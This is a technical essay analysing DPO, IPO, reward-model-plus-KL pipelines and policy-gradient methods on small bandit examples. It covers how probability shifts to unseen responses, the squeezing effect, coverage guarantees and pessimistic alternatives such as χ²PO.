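In the tabular case, the log-ratios diverge slowly. For long runs, the implicit reward gap, 2βc, is roughly log(2β²·η·k), where η is the learning rate and k the number of steps, so it grows without bound. A small β makes the early gradients small but also delays the point at which the sigmoid flattens. From the reference policy, reaching c = 1 therefore takes about 40 steps at β = 1 and 210 at β = 0.1, but reaching c = 3 takes about 2,040 steps at β = 1 and only 710 at β = 0.1.

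With unanimous labels, training has no endpoint, so the reported policy depends on when training is stopped. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a form of regularisation, and it does keep the winner-to-loser ratio finite. Its effect on the unseen response, y_3, depends on the starting policy. From the uniform policy, stopping early leaves y_3 closer to its reference probability. From (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the probability of y_3 is highest at step 100, and a stopping rule based on the loss might well stop there because the loss has nearly flattened by then.

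IPO stops the divergence by giving the log-ratio gap a finite target of 1/(2β). In the IPO paper's two-response example with a uniform reference policy, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), or 0.62 at β = 1, whereas DPO pushes it towards 1. But a tabular IPO run follows the same path as DPO and stops at c = 1/(4β). From (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) with β = 0.5, it stops at (0.122, 0.805, 0.074), where the unseen response has risen from 0.05 to 0.074. IPO prevents the overfitting to unanimous labels, but in this case it makes the unseen response's rise last, whereas under DPO the rise is temporary.

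### When the responses share parameters

In a shared-parameter policy, a small step changes the unseen response's logit by

Δs_3 = η·β·σ(−z)·(k_31 − k_32),

where k_ij is the dot product of the gradients of s_i and s_j with respect to the weights. In a tabular policy k_31 and k_32 are zero. In a network, the logit of y_3 rises if its gradient resembles the winner's more than the loser's. If k_31 − k_32 exceeds k_11 − k_12, it rises faster than the winner's own logit, and y_3 can overtake the winner if this persists. Tabular policies rule that out.

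Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, base their analysis on a matrix of such dot products, the empirical neural tangent kernel. Kim and colleagues saw the effect directly when they took one gradient step on a single preference pair. The probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely.

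Sharing can also lower the winner's probability. To first order, the change in log π(y_1) is proportional to the squared length of its gradient minus the dot product of that gradient with the gradient of log π(y_2). For a tabular policy this difference is 1 − π(y_1) + π(y_2), which is always positive before convergence. In a network, two responses that share most of their features can have a dot product large enough to make the difference negative, and then both probabilities fall.

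### The 3D-Properties toy model

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network in which DPO favours responses absent from the preference data. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation of training into only suppressing those responses, and dispersion of probability onto unseen responses. They criticise Xu and colleagues for analysing the endpoint of optimisation but not how training reaches it.

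The toy model has four prompts and ten responses. Responses 1 to 4 are chosen, 5 to 8 are rejected, and 9 and 10 appear in no preference pair. A three-layer network takes a one-hot vector and outputs a distribution over the ten responses. Each prompt has one optimal response, and training pairs it with another response drawn at random from the same mini-batch. Before DPO, the network learns a hand-set starting distribution. In the main run, each chosen or rejected response starts with probability 0.12, which leaves 0.02 for each unseen response.

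Over 2,000 epochs, the chosen responses first gain probability and the rejected ones lose it. Later the chosen responses decline too, and the lost probability moves to the two unseen responses. Other runs use an initial probability of 0.12 to imitate responses sampled from the policy, or 0.02 to imitate responses from elsewhere. The effects are mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both start at 0.12. In that case, the optimal response peaks at about 0.6 and little probability moves to the unseen ones.

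That comparison is confounded because it also changes the unseen responses' starting share. With ten responses in total, setting each of the eight seen ones to 0.02 leaves 84% of the initial probability for the two unseen ones, compared with 4% in the main run. A large unseen share at the end is therefore weak evidence of dispersion.

Yan and colleagues explain the late decline through the gradients of the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The ratio of the rejected response's gradient to the chosen one's is −π(y_1)/π(y_2). As π(y_2) approaches zero with β below 1, the gradient for the rejected response goes to infinity and the gradient for the chosen one goes to zero, so DPO supposedly stops controlling the chosen response's probability.

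This can't be the whole explanation, because the same formulas hold for a tabular policy, where the chosen response's probability never falls. Training adjusts logits or weights, not probabilities directly, and the gradients for the two logits are always equal and opposite. The paper's appendix also finds that the gradients for individual token logits are of similar size for both responses. If the paper's main experiment used a separate logit for every prompt and response, the chosen response would gain probability at every step and the unseen responses would never gain any.

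That leaves the network's shared weights. Yan and colleagues partly rely on a similar explanation when they say that a chosen response's probability tends to fall with the rejected one's because the two share tokens and patterns. The toy responses have no tokens, so the link between them has to come from the hidden layers. The experiment is good evidence that a policy with shared parameters can reach the bad outcomes the loss permits. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, and the experimenters say the toy model amplifies the effect. The toy model is trained on the same pairs repeatedly, whereas DPO on language models typically runs for about one epoch.

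One proposed remedy adds the usual supervised loss on the chosen response, −γ·log π(y_1), to the loss. In a tabular policy, the gradient of this term with respect to s_3 is γ·π(y_3), so training now directly lowers s_3 whether the unseen response y_3 is good or bad.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explain more specifically where the lost probability goes. They isolate the downward push on the loser and analyse its effect under a softmax. A gradient ascent step of size h on −log π(y_2) lowers the loser's logit by h·(1 − π(y_2)) and raises every other logit by h times that response's own probability, so the most likely of the other responses gets the largest increase. They prove that the loser's probability must fall and that the probability of the most likely other response must rise. When the distribution is very peaked, every response except that one loses probability, and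 the effect is stronger when the loser was already unlikely.

In the policy (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), the unseen y_3 dominates. A gradient step with h = 1 that pushes down only y_2 changes the logits by +0.05, −0.95 and +0.90, and the new policy is (0.023, 0.008, 0.969). The winner, y_1, loses more than half its probability even though its logit increases.

Ren and Sutherland checked the pattern in a logistic regression with 50 classes, five random features and a step size of 0.5. When the distribution was nearly flat, the probability taken from one class spread evenly over the rest. When the distribution was concentrated on classes 5 to 11, pushing down the most likely class, class 11, mostly raised the probabilities of classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 10^(−5), sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered those of all the others, including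 the three that had been fairly likely.

But the effect disappears in the bandit with one preference pair, because DPO also pushes the winner up. In the numerical example, the upward push changes the logits by +0.95, −0.05 and −0.90. Adding these to the changes from the downward push gives +1, −1 and 0, which is the tabular DPO update again. The policy moves to (0.129, 0.017, 0.854), so the dominant unseen response loses probability. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which occurs when both pushes act in the same context. In a language model, the cancellation is incomplete once the two responses diverge, because each later token follows a different prefix.

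So the rise of an unseen response in a one-step tabular bandit shouldn't be called squeezing. In the tabular bandit, y_3 rises only if the loser starts out more likely than the winner, whereas squeezing is worst when the loser starts out very unlikely. Varying the loser's starting probability is an easy way to tell the two mechanisms apart.

Ren and Sutherland also tracked the effect in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the log-probability of nearly every response they followed fell. It rose, from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, only for a sequence made by taking the most likely token at each position along the chosen response. Fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely, weakened the effect. A later paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*,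 attributes squeezing to updates that grow rapidly along directions where the loss is sharply curved.

### What to log in a reproduction

The loss, the implicit reward gap and the share of pairs ranked correctly depend only on the ratio of the compared responses' probabilities, so they cannot be used to track the probability of y_3. When the policy starts at (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly after one step, but the policy still produces the losing response almost nine times in ten. A reproduction should record the probability of every response before the first update and after each step.

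A run should record the logits as well as the probabilities. If y_3 gains probability while its logit stays fixed, normalisation is the cause; if the logit moves, shared parameters or weight decay are involved. A tabular run with one pair can also be checked exactly, because s_3, the sum s_1 + s_2 and the ratio π(y_1)·π(y_2)/π(y_3)² must all stay constant. The ratio equals 18 throughout the table above. For the loser, log-probabilities are safer than probabilities, since the plots by Yan and colleagues run down to about 10^(−38), close to where single-precision numbers lose accuracy.

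Averages over several prompts can hide a single failure, so Yan and colleagues also plot the lowest chosen and the highest rejected probability. When there are too many responses to list, Ren and Sutherland's procedure is a good one to follow. Every 25 updates, they measured the probabilities of several types of response to 500 prompts, along with that of the most likely token sequence. All the other curves fell, so without this last one the plot would not have shown where the probability went.

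Running several random seeds matters most for networks, where the initial weights determine how strongly the responses are coupled. The seed has no effect on a tabular run that starts from fixed values and uses the full dataset at every step. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained their three-response tabular bandits for 18,000 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine. They used ten seeds, and the confidence intervals were barely visible.

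Checking the gradient by hand shows that the printed dataset for one of those bandits is probably missing a comparison. The dataset has only two, y_a ≻ y_b and y_b ≻ y_a. The paper reports that DPO ignores the reference policy on it, as part of an argument that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. But with this dataset the gradient for y_c's logit is always zero, and the gradients from the two comparisons cancel at the start, so a tabular policy should stay close to the reference. The reported result would make sense if y_c had lost at least one comparison.

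## Solving the same example with a reward model and a KL penalty

In the bandit where y_1 wins 70% of its comparisons with y_2, DPO training from the reference policy (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) with β = 0.5 settles at (0.211, 0.698, 0.091), so the unseen response y_3 gains probability. The reward-model pipeline can end at exactly the same policy when trained on the same comparisons, so DPO's lack of a reward model does not by itself explain the gain.

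### A reward model that starts at zero

A tabular reward model has one free score per response. Suppose all three scores start at zero. The reward-model loss depends only on r̂(y_1) − r̂(y_2), so each gradient step raises r̂(y_1), lowers r̂(y_2) by the same amount and leaves r̂(y_3) at zero. Training settles when the gap reaches log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The closed-form optimum then multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and divides by the sum, Z = 0.552:

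| Response | π_ref | Fitted reward | π_ref·exp(r̂/β) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 0.05 | 0.424 | 0.117 | 0.211 |
| y_2 | 0.90 | −0.424 | 0.386 | 0.698 |
| y_3 (unseen) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.091 |

The agreement with DPO holds at every step of training. Multiplying the change in each DPO logit by β gives a score, and the DPO loss equals the reward-model loss on these scores. Gradient descent on the logits with learning rate η therefore changes the scores exactly as gradient descent on a reward table with learning rate β²η would. At β = 0.5, a DPO run with a learning rate of 0.1 matches a reward-model run with a learning rate of 0.025. If both runs stop after the same number of steps, the optimal policy for the learned rewards under the KL penalty has the same probabilities as the DPO policy, whatever the comparisons are. So the temporary rise of y_3 under unanimous labels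 also appears in the reward-model pipeline if reward-model training stops early.

If DPO and the pipeline disagree in a tabular experiment, the cause must be the reward model's starting scores, the optimiser's settings or inexact policy optimisation. One such setting is weight decay, which pulls both the reward table and DPO's logits towards zero. Zero rewards correspond to the reference policy, while zero logits correspond to the uniform policy.

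The KL penalty treats unseen responses like any others, so it doesn't prevent the probability of y_3 from rising. The optimal policy raises the probability of every response whose reward exceeds β·log Z, here −0.297. This threshold is negative because the reference policy mostly produces y_2, which has a reward of −0.424, so a reward of zero is enough to raise the probability of y_3. To keep y_3 at 0.05, the reward model would have to score it at −0.319, and nothing in the data supports that score.

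### An erroneous reward for the unseen response

Now suppose the reward model gives y_3 a score of 1. The reward-model loss stays at its minimum of 0.611 because y_3 doesn't appear in the preference data. Its entry in the sum rises from 0.050 to 0.05·e² = 0.369, and its optimal probability rises to 0.42. The table shows the result for several scores.

| Reward for y_3 | Optimal policy (y_1, y_2, y_3) | KL from reference |
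|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.229, 0.758, 0.013) | 0.20 |
| 0 | (0.211, 0.698, 0.091) | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.134, 0.442, 0.424) | 0.72 |
| 2 | (0.036, 0.119, 0.845) | 2.13 |

A smaller β makes the error more damaging. With the same three fitted rewards and a score of 1 for y_3, β = 0.1 gives y_3 a probability of 0.997.

In a tabular reward model, an error like this can only come from the starting scores. Training never changes the difference between r̂(y_3) and the average of r̂(y_1) and r̂(y_2), and once the gap between y_1 and y_2 has settled, that difference determines the policy. If all three starting scores come from a standard normal distribution, the difference exceeds 1 for about one seed in five, and y_3 then ends with a probability of at least 0.42. DPO avoids this source of error when it starts from the reference policy, because its implicit rewards then all start at zero. In this small setting,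 the pipeline is therefore riskier than DPO unless someone chooses its starting scores carefully.

### When the two methods have the same solutions

The policy (0.134, 0.442, 0.424) also minimises the DPO loss, since the ratio of y_1 to y_2 is unchanged. Conversely, when the reference policy is positive everywhere and the reward model can represent any scores, any positive DPO minimiser π can be obtained with a reward model and a KL penalty. If the scores are π's implicit rewards, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the closed form returns π exactly, with Z = 1. This is why the proper-subset theorem of Xu and colleagues needs a reference policy that gives some response zero probability.

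For example, the policy (0.023, 0.077, 0.900) minimises the DPO loss and produces the unseen response 90% of the time. The pipeline returns the same policy if the reward model scores the responses −0.383, −1.231 and 1.445. The gap between the first two scores is 0.847, which matches the preference labels.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a more general equality that also covers multi-step problems. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy class represents implicitly, and that this class contains the best unrestricted policies. The theorem treats each method's optimum as a single policy, but with an unseen response there are many optima, so here the equality is between the two sets of optima.

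The 70% example also contradicts the claim by Yang and colleagues that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy prefers the winner in every pair. Here the optimal policy prefers y_2, by 0.698 to 0.211, yet the two methods have the same exact solution. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO continuing to push the policy's log-ratio above the reference's. With mixed labels, however, DPO stops pushing at the pipeline's solution, and with unanimous labels the fitted reward gap also grows without limit.

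### Bounded rewards

Differences appear once the reward model cannot take arbitrary values. Song and colleagues assume that every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, and prove that the pipeline's exact solution then satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

In the proof, substituting the closed form into the divergence gives KL = E_π[r̂]/β − log Z, where E_π is the average over responses from π. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least E_ref[r̂]/β, where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. The divergence is therefore at most (E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂])/β, which is at most 2R′/β because the absolute value of r̂ is at most R′.

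With the erroneous score of 1 and β = 0.5, R′ is 1, the bound on the divergence is 4, and the actual divergence is 0.72. The bound excludes no policy here, because even one that always produced y_3 would have a divergence of only log 20 ≈ 3.0. It becomes informative for rarer responses. Since Z is at least exp(−R′/β), a bounded reward also limits each response's probability π(y) to at most exp(2R′/β) times π_ref(y). With R′ = 1, that factor is about 55 at β = 0.5 and about 490 million at β = 0.1, so at the lower β the limit does not constrain a response with a reference probability of one in a million.

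Clipping the scores more tightly, to between −0.5 and 0.5, does not change the rewards of y_1 and y_2 but halves the error on y_3, whose probability falls from 0.42 to 0.21.

Song and colleagues use the KL bound to show that the pipeline can do well under partial coverage. Let C be the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) among policies whose divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on responses from the reference policy, the pipeline's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective J is at most of order C·√ε. Their guarantee for DPO has the same form, but C must be the largest ratio among all policies, including those far from the reference.

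The two constants differ sharply when π_ref(y_3) = 0. If the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), any policy that produces y_3 has infinite KL divergence from it, so the pipeline's C is at most 2, while DPO's is infinite. In the repaired version of the three-response example, implicit rewards for y_1 and y_2 that were both 0.1 too low moved 9.5% of DPO's probability to y_3. The same errors in a separate reward model cancel when the probabilities are normalised, so the pipeline returns the correct policy, (0.8, 0.2, 0).

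For the reference policy (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), both constants are 20, so the theorem gives the pipeline no advantage. Song and colleagues assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy. About one pair in ten would then include y_3, and the labels on those pairs would correct a wrong score. The 70% data omit y_3 even though the reference policy produces it, so nothing in them ensures that the reward is accurate on y_3. If its true reward is zero, scoring it at 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.05 and lowers J by 0.20.

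Song and colleagues concede that the pipeline fails when the reward for y_3 is unbounded, but they think this is unrealistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. However, when π_ref(y_3) is small but positive, an ordinary, finite error in the reward is enough to cause the failure. If the other responses have rewards near zero, y_3 reaches 50% probability once its reward is about β·log(1/π_ref(y_3)). For a reference probability of one in a million, that is 6.9 at β = 0.5 and 1.4 at β = 0.1.

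The KL penalty also isn't a form of pessimism. As Song and colleagues note, a policy can have a modest KL divergence and still produce some response exponentially more often than the reference does. They therefore conjecture that good coverage of the optimal policy alone isn't enough for the pipeline, whereas it is enough for an explicitly pessimistic method, though the known one takes too much computation to run on language models.

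### A KL penalty on the policy's own samples

A KL penalty can also reach unseen responses without a separate reward model. Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds λ times the KL divergence, estimated on unlabelled samples from the current policy.

In the 70% example, HyPO with a very small λ selects the policy with the lowest KL divergence among the many that minimise the DPO loss. That policy is (0.218, 0.722, 0.059). The unseen response, y_3, ends near its reference probability of 0.05, compared with 0.091 for both plain DPO and the pipeline with a zero score. It still rises slightly, because moving a little probability to y_3 reduces the divergence from the other two responses by more than it adds. HyPO has no separate score for y_3 that could be wrong, so the starting scores of a reward table don't matter.

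Sampling also allows training on prompts that have no preference pairs. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage of PPO, which can generate responses to these prompts, score them and penalise departure from the reference policy. In a fully tabular problem, the extra prompts change nothing. DPO does not change their logits, and a reward table that starts at zero gives all their responses the same reward, so the reference policy is already optimal. With shared parameters, training on one prompt can shift the policy on a prompt without pairs, and no term in DPO's loss measures that shift. A KL penalty on the extra prompts discourages it, though the reward model's scores on those prompts may also be wrong.

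### Separate reward and policy classes

In practice the reward model and the policy are different networks, often of different sizes, and they can generalise differently to y_3. Suppose the policy stays tabular but the reward model is linear in a single feature, with values of 1 for y_1, −1 for y_2 and 3 for y_3. Fitting the 70% labels gives a weight of 0.424, so the reward model scores y_3 at 1.27 and the optimal policy assigns it a probability of 0.56. If the feature value of y_3 is −3 instead, its score is −1.27 and its probability is 0.008. DPO with a tabular policy gives 0.091 in both cases. Whether using the reward model helps therefore depends on whether it extrapolates correctly to y_3.

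Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse such mismatches in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and therefore accurate preference probabilities for every pair of responses. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy, the pipeline does at least as well as DPO. If the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as the pipeline. When both are too limited, either method can do better, unless the two classes represent the same rewards, in which case the methods do equally well.

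Nearly the same three-response bandit demonstrates both directions. Responses a_1 and a_2 have a true reward of r, a_3 has a reward of zero, and the reference policy is uniform. The restriction is a linear model in which the features of a_3 are the average of those of a_1 and a_2, so its score must lie midway between theirs.

If the restriction applies to the policy, DPO is stuck at the uniform policy. It can't raise a_1 and a_2 together relative to a_3, and raising one at the expense of the other fits the comparisons worse. The pipeline knows the true reward and maximises J directly. Giving nearly all the probability to a_1 alone avoids a_3, and is worth the KL cost if β is small. If the restriction applies to the reward model, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so the pipeline stays at the uniform policy while an unrestricted DPO policy reaches the true optimum. With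 r = 1 and β = 0.1, the values of J are:

| Restricted part | Pipeline | DPO | Best unrestricted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.890 | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Reward model | 0.667 | 0.959 | 0.959 |

The pipeline's advantage in the first row depends on β. At β = 1 the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward, and the uniform policy is the best either method can find in the restricted class.

These bandits contain no unseen responses, so missing comparisons can't explain the gaps they show. An experiment in which two neural networks differ on y_3 may combine both effects. Shi and colleagues also find that the methods need different amounts of data. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the part of the reward to be learned, a suitable reward estimator has an error of order k·log(d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. DPO has to fit a combination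 of the reward and the reference policy's future behaviour, and this combination may not be sparse even when the reward is.

### Exact optimisation is not PPO

All the pipeline results above use the closed-form optimum. PPO approaches this optimum through sampled gradient steps and may end at a better or worse policy. If y_3 has a reference probability of one in a million and an erroneous reward of 1.4, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 gives it about half the probability, but 100,000 samples from the reference policy have only a 10% chance of containing it. A short PPO run would probably never sample y_3, so its good result would be little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty.

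Policy gradients can also fail when the reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a bandit in which the probability of the best response falls close to zero before training reaches the optimum. For a small target error ε, the best response has a reward of 1, the runner-up has 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε other responses have zero. The starting policy gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and the runner-up 1/3, and splits the remaining 1/2 evenly among the others.

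The policy is tabular, the gradients are exact, and training uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO builds. Under a softmax, the gradient for a response's logit is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Both good responses start with almost the same advantage, but the runner-up is twice as likely, so its logit initially rises about twice as fast. The runner-up ends up with most of the probability, displacing both the zero-reward responses and the best one. By then the average reward is close to the runner-up's, so the best response has a tiny advantage as well as a tiny probability, and there is almost no gradient to raise its logit.

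Huang and colleagues prove that the best response's probability must fall below 7·exp(−1/(4√ε)) before the policy comes permanently within ε of the maximum reward. For ε = 0.0001, that is less than one in ten billion, and recovery takes more than 50 billion steps at the highest learning rate the theorem allows. The average reward rises throughout the collapse, so a reward curve would not reveal it. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent the collapse, because any penalty weak enough to permit the final policy is too weak to stop the collapse in time.

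DPO's tabular gradient has no such factor of π(y). If a response wins its comparisons, its probability rises relative to the losing responses at a rate that depends on how well the policy fits the labels, regardless of how rare the response has become. This protects only responses that appear in the preference pairs.

The proposed remedy is to periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy, which permits a strong KL penalty without holding the policy near its starting point. In an illustrative run with rewards of 1, 0.8 and a hundred zeros, REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting every 100 steps cut this to 2,911 steps, and every 10 steps to 520.

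However, resets depend on the reward being right. Solving the KL-regularised problem exactly after each of t resets, counting the initial reference as the first, gives a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(t·r̂/β), which is the same as solving it once with β divided by t. In the 70% example with the erroneous score of 1, the probability of y_3 rises from 0.42 after one round to 0.86 after two and 0.97 after three.

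## Running both methods on bandits with sampled comparisons

With a tabular policy and a reward table that starts at zero, DPO and the reward-model pipeline produce the same policy from the same pairs. Experiments that report a difference between them use neural networks, several prompts or randomly drawn comparisons, and often change more than one thing at a time.

### Eight prompts and eight responses

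Xu and colleagues followed their three-response counterexample with a small training experiment using eight prompts and eight responses. The best response to each prompt is the one with the same number. They drew random preference pairs consistent with this rule, covering only a few of the possible comparisons for each prompt. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks that took the prompt as a one-hot vector.

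DPO raised the probability of several responses that the preference pairs did not cover, in one case from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. The reward model also mistakenly gave high scores to some responses outside the data. PPO's policy still kept the probability of these responses low and learned the best response to each prompt.

Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty for PPO's better result, but the penalty can't be the whole explanation. It pulls a response towards its reference probability, here 0.11, so PPO can push an overrated response below 0.11 only if the reward model scores another response higher. Suppose the best response and an overrated one both have a reference probability of 0.11, with scores of 3 and 2, and the other six responses score zero. The optimal policy gives the overrated response a probability below 0.0001 at β = 0.1 and 0.21 at β = 1, so in this case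 a stronger KL penalty makes the problem worse.

The experiment shows that a trained DPO network can favour unseen responses while PPO avoids them, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Xu and colleagues give training settings only for their language-model runs, so readers cannot check β, the number of pairs or the number of seeds.

*Rethinking DPO* has a still smaller version, with four prompts, four responses and one random pair per prompt, which leaves two responses per prompt unseen. The policy is a two-layer network with 32 hidden units. DPO failed to suppress some of the unseen responses, most clearly for two of the prompts, but the paper's own method, BDPO, did suppress them. BDPO replaces the loser's probability in the loss with a mixture of that probability and the loser's reference probability. The mixture can't fall to zero, so once the loser's probability is close to zero, the loss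 can fall further only if the winner gains probability. With a single pair, the only minimiser gives the winner a probability of 1.

This experiment has no reward-model condition and only one run per configuration. Its appendix also describes two chosen and two rejected responses for each prompt, so all four would normally appear in the preference data.

### Separating new prompts from unseen responses

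*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) compares DPO with two versions of the reward-model pipeline. One version optimises the policy on the prompts in the preference data, and the other on a larger set of new prompts without preference labels. Both average over all possible responses exactly, so sampling noise from PPO does not affect the results. Every method uses a uniform reference policy and β = 0.01, and a uniform policy also generated the responses in the preference pairs. The results are averages over ten seeds, after dropping the best and the worst.

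In the linear bandit, the prompt is a number s between 0 and 1, there are four responses a = 0, 1, 2, 3, and the true reward is

r(s, a) = (a + 1)·cos(πs) + 2·sin(πs)/(a + 1).

The best response is a = 3 when s is below about 0.35 and a = 0 when it is above. The data consist of 20 preference pairs, plus 200 new prompts for the second version of the pipeline. The reward model always has the two correct features. The policy has the same features in one run and versions with sine and cosine swapped in the other.

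The neural bandit has 50-dimensional prompts, ten responses, 50 preference pairs and up to 500 new prompts. The reward model and the policy are separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. The table gives the gap in true reward between the best policy and each trained policy, so lower is better.

| Setting | DPO | Pipeline, same prompts | Pipeline, new prompts | Share of gain from new prompts |
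|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 | 17% |
| Linear, different features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 | 7% |
| Neural | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1855 | 55% |

The second column of results keeps the same prompts as the first but lets the reward model score responses missing from the pairs. The third column adds new prompts. In the linear bandits, most of the gain comes from scoring the missing responses, but in the neural bandit more than half comes from the new prompts. A modest number of new prompts is enough, since 100 already reduce the neural gap to 0.1967.

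However, the first step does not isolate the effect of unseen responses. With the same features and a uniform reference policy, DPO's implicit rewards and the reward model belong to the same linear class, so the two methods' exact solutions are the same for every prompt, whether or not it appears in the data. The differences in the first row must therefore come from the optimisation.

The small β makes this likely. At the exact solution, the policy's parameters are 100 times the reward model's, or about 100 and 200 if the fitted reward is close to the truth. The experiment trains policies using AdaGrad with a step size of 0.1. With gradients of constant size, AdaGrad moves a parameter by about 0.2·√k in k steps, so a parameter would take about a million steps to reach 200.

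In the second row, the policy cannot represent the pipeline's exact solution, but the reward model can represent the true reward. This kind of mismatch favours the pipeline even with unlimited data and no unseen responses. The neural row is the fairest comparison of the three because the two networks are the same size, although they may generalise differently from 50 pairs.

Li and colleagues also derive error bounds for β = 0. The pipeline's shortfall is at most twice the sum of the reward error and the error from having a finite set of prompts. The bound for a method that optimises only on the responses in the data has a third term, for the error from having a finite set of responses. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that one method beats the other. The reward error is the largest error over all prompts and responses, and generating more responses doesn't reduce it.

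### Three arms and uneven sampling

Barla and colleagues built a cleaner test with one prompt and three responses, or arms. The rewards are Gaussian with means of 1, 1.5 and 1 and variances of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so arm 2 is the best and the least noisy. Both responses in each pair come from the data distribution (0.04, 0.93, 0.03). Every arm can therefore appear in the data, but arms 1 and 3 are rare, so the test is more about scarce responses than absent ones.

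About 87% of the sampled pairs compare an arm with itself, usually arm 2 with arm 2, and so provide no information about rewards. In 100 pairs, about seven compare arm 1 with arm 2, and five or six compare arm 3 with arm 2. Based on the mean rewards, arm 2 should win 62% of these comparisons, or about 59% if the rewards are redrawn for each comparison.

With so few comparisons, a worse arm often beats a better one in most of them. If arm 1 meets arm 2 seven times and arm 3 meets arm 2 five times, the chance that at least one of arms 1 and 3 wins most of its comparisons is about one half.

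The estimates for rare arms err in both directions and aren't too high on average. But a method that maximizes estimated reward shifts probability towards bad arms that are overestimated, while underestimating a bad arm does no harm. For the difference between arms 3 and 2 to be twice its standard error, arm 3 would need roughly 65 to 120 comparisons with arm 2, which means collecting about 1,200 to 2,100 pairs.

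In the first experiment, where the reference policy equals the data distribution, Barla and colleagues found that DPO did worse than two pessimistic methods, χ²PO and their own PEPO. They did not run a separate reward-model pipeline.

### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

The theory behind this result depends on how well the data cover a policy. Let μ be the data distribution and define

C(π) = Σ_y π(y)²/μ(y).

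For a policy that always picks the same arm, C(π) is one divided by that arm's share of the data, so it is 1.08 for arm 2, 25 for arm 1 and 33 for arm 3.

This quantity limits how much a reward error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. If e(y) is the error in the estimated reward of y, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_y π(y)·|e(y)| ≤ √C(π) · √( Σ_y μ(y)·e(y)² ).

The last factor is the typical error on the data distribution, which shrinks as the dataset grows. A policy that always picks arm 3 can have an error √33 ≈ 5.8 times as large.

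A method has a single-policy guarantee if the number of pairs it needs to match some good policy π* depends on C(π*) alone. Under an all-policy guarantee, that number depends on the largest C(π) of any policy, including bad ones. In the three-arm bandit these values are 1.08 and 33, so the all-policy guarantee requires about 31 times as many pairs. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee. Both guarantees cover the worst case, so DPO can do much better on a particular dataset.

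Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a single-policy guarantee by penalising C(π) directly, with π_ref in place of μ. Apart from constants, C(π) is then the χ² divergence from the reference policy, which gives χ²PO its name. The change to DPO is small. Where the DPO loss has log(π/π_ref), χ²PO has

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref).

The first term makes the method pessimistic, and the logarithm keeps every probability positive. With rewards between 0 and R, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β under χ²PO. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

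In the three-arm bandit, suppose the fitted rewards wrongly put arm 1 above arm 2 by 0.5 and arm 3 below arm 2 by 0.5. With β = 0.1 and the reference policy equal to the data distribution, DPO's solution gives arm 1 a probability of 0.86. The χ²PO solution gives arm 1 a probability of 0.17 and arm 2 a probability of 0.83.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with their own bandit. It has a safe action with a reward of 0.5, a good one with a reward of 1, a bad one with a reward of 0, and a fourth that also has a reward of 0. For a dataset of n pairs, the reference policy gives the safe action a probability of 1/2, the good and bad actions 1/(2n) each, and the fourth the remainder. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one in which the good and bad actions have their rewards swapped.

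With n = 10, about 12% of sampled datasets contain neither rare action, so their pairs can't distinguish the two reward functions. If the learner then picks the wrong one, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the bad action a probability of 0.94, and the expected true reward is 0.03. χ²PO gives the bad action a probability of 0.26, and the expected true reward is 0.36.

Much of this advantage comes from using the same β for both methods. DPO achieves 0.34 with its best β of about 0.55. Huang and colleagues therefore need a more elaborate construction to prove that no choice of β fixes DPO. They also show that adding a supervised loss to DPO does not solve the problem.

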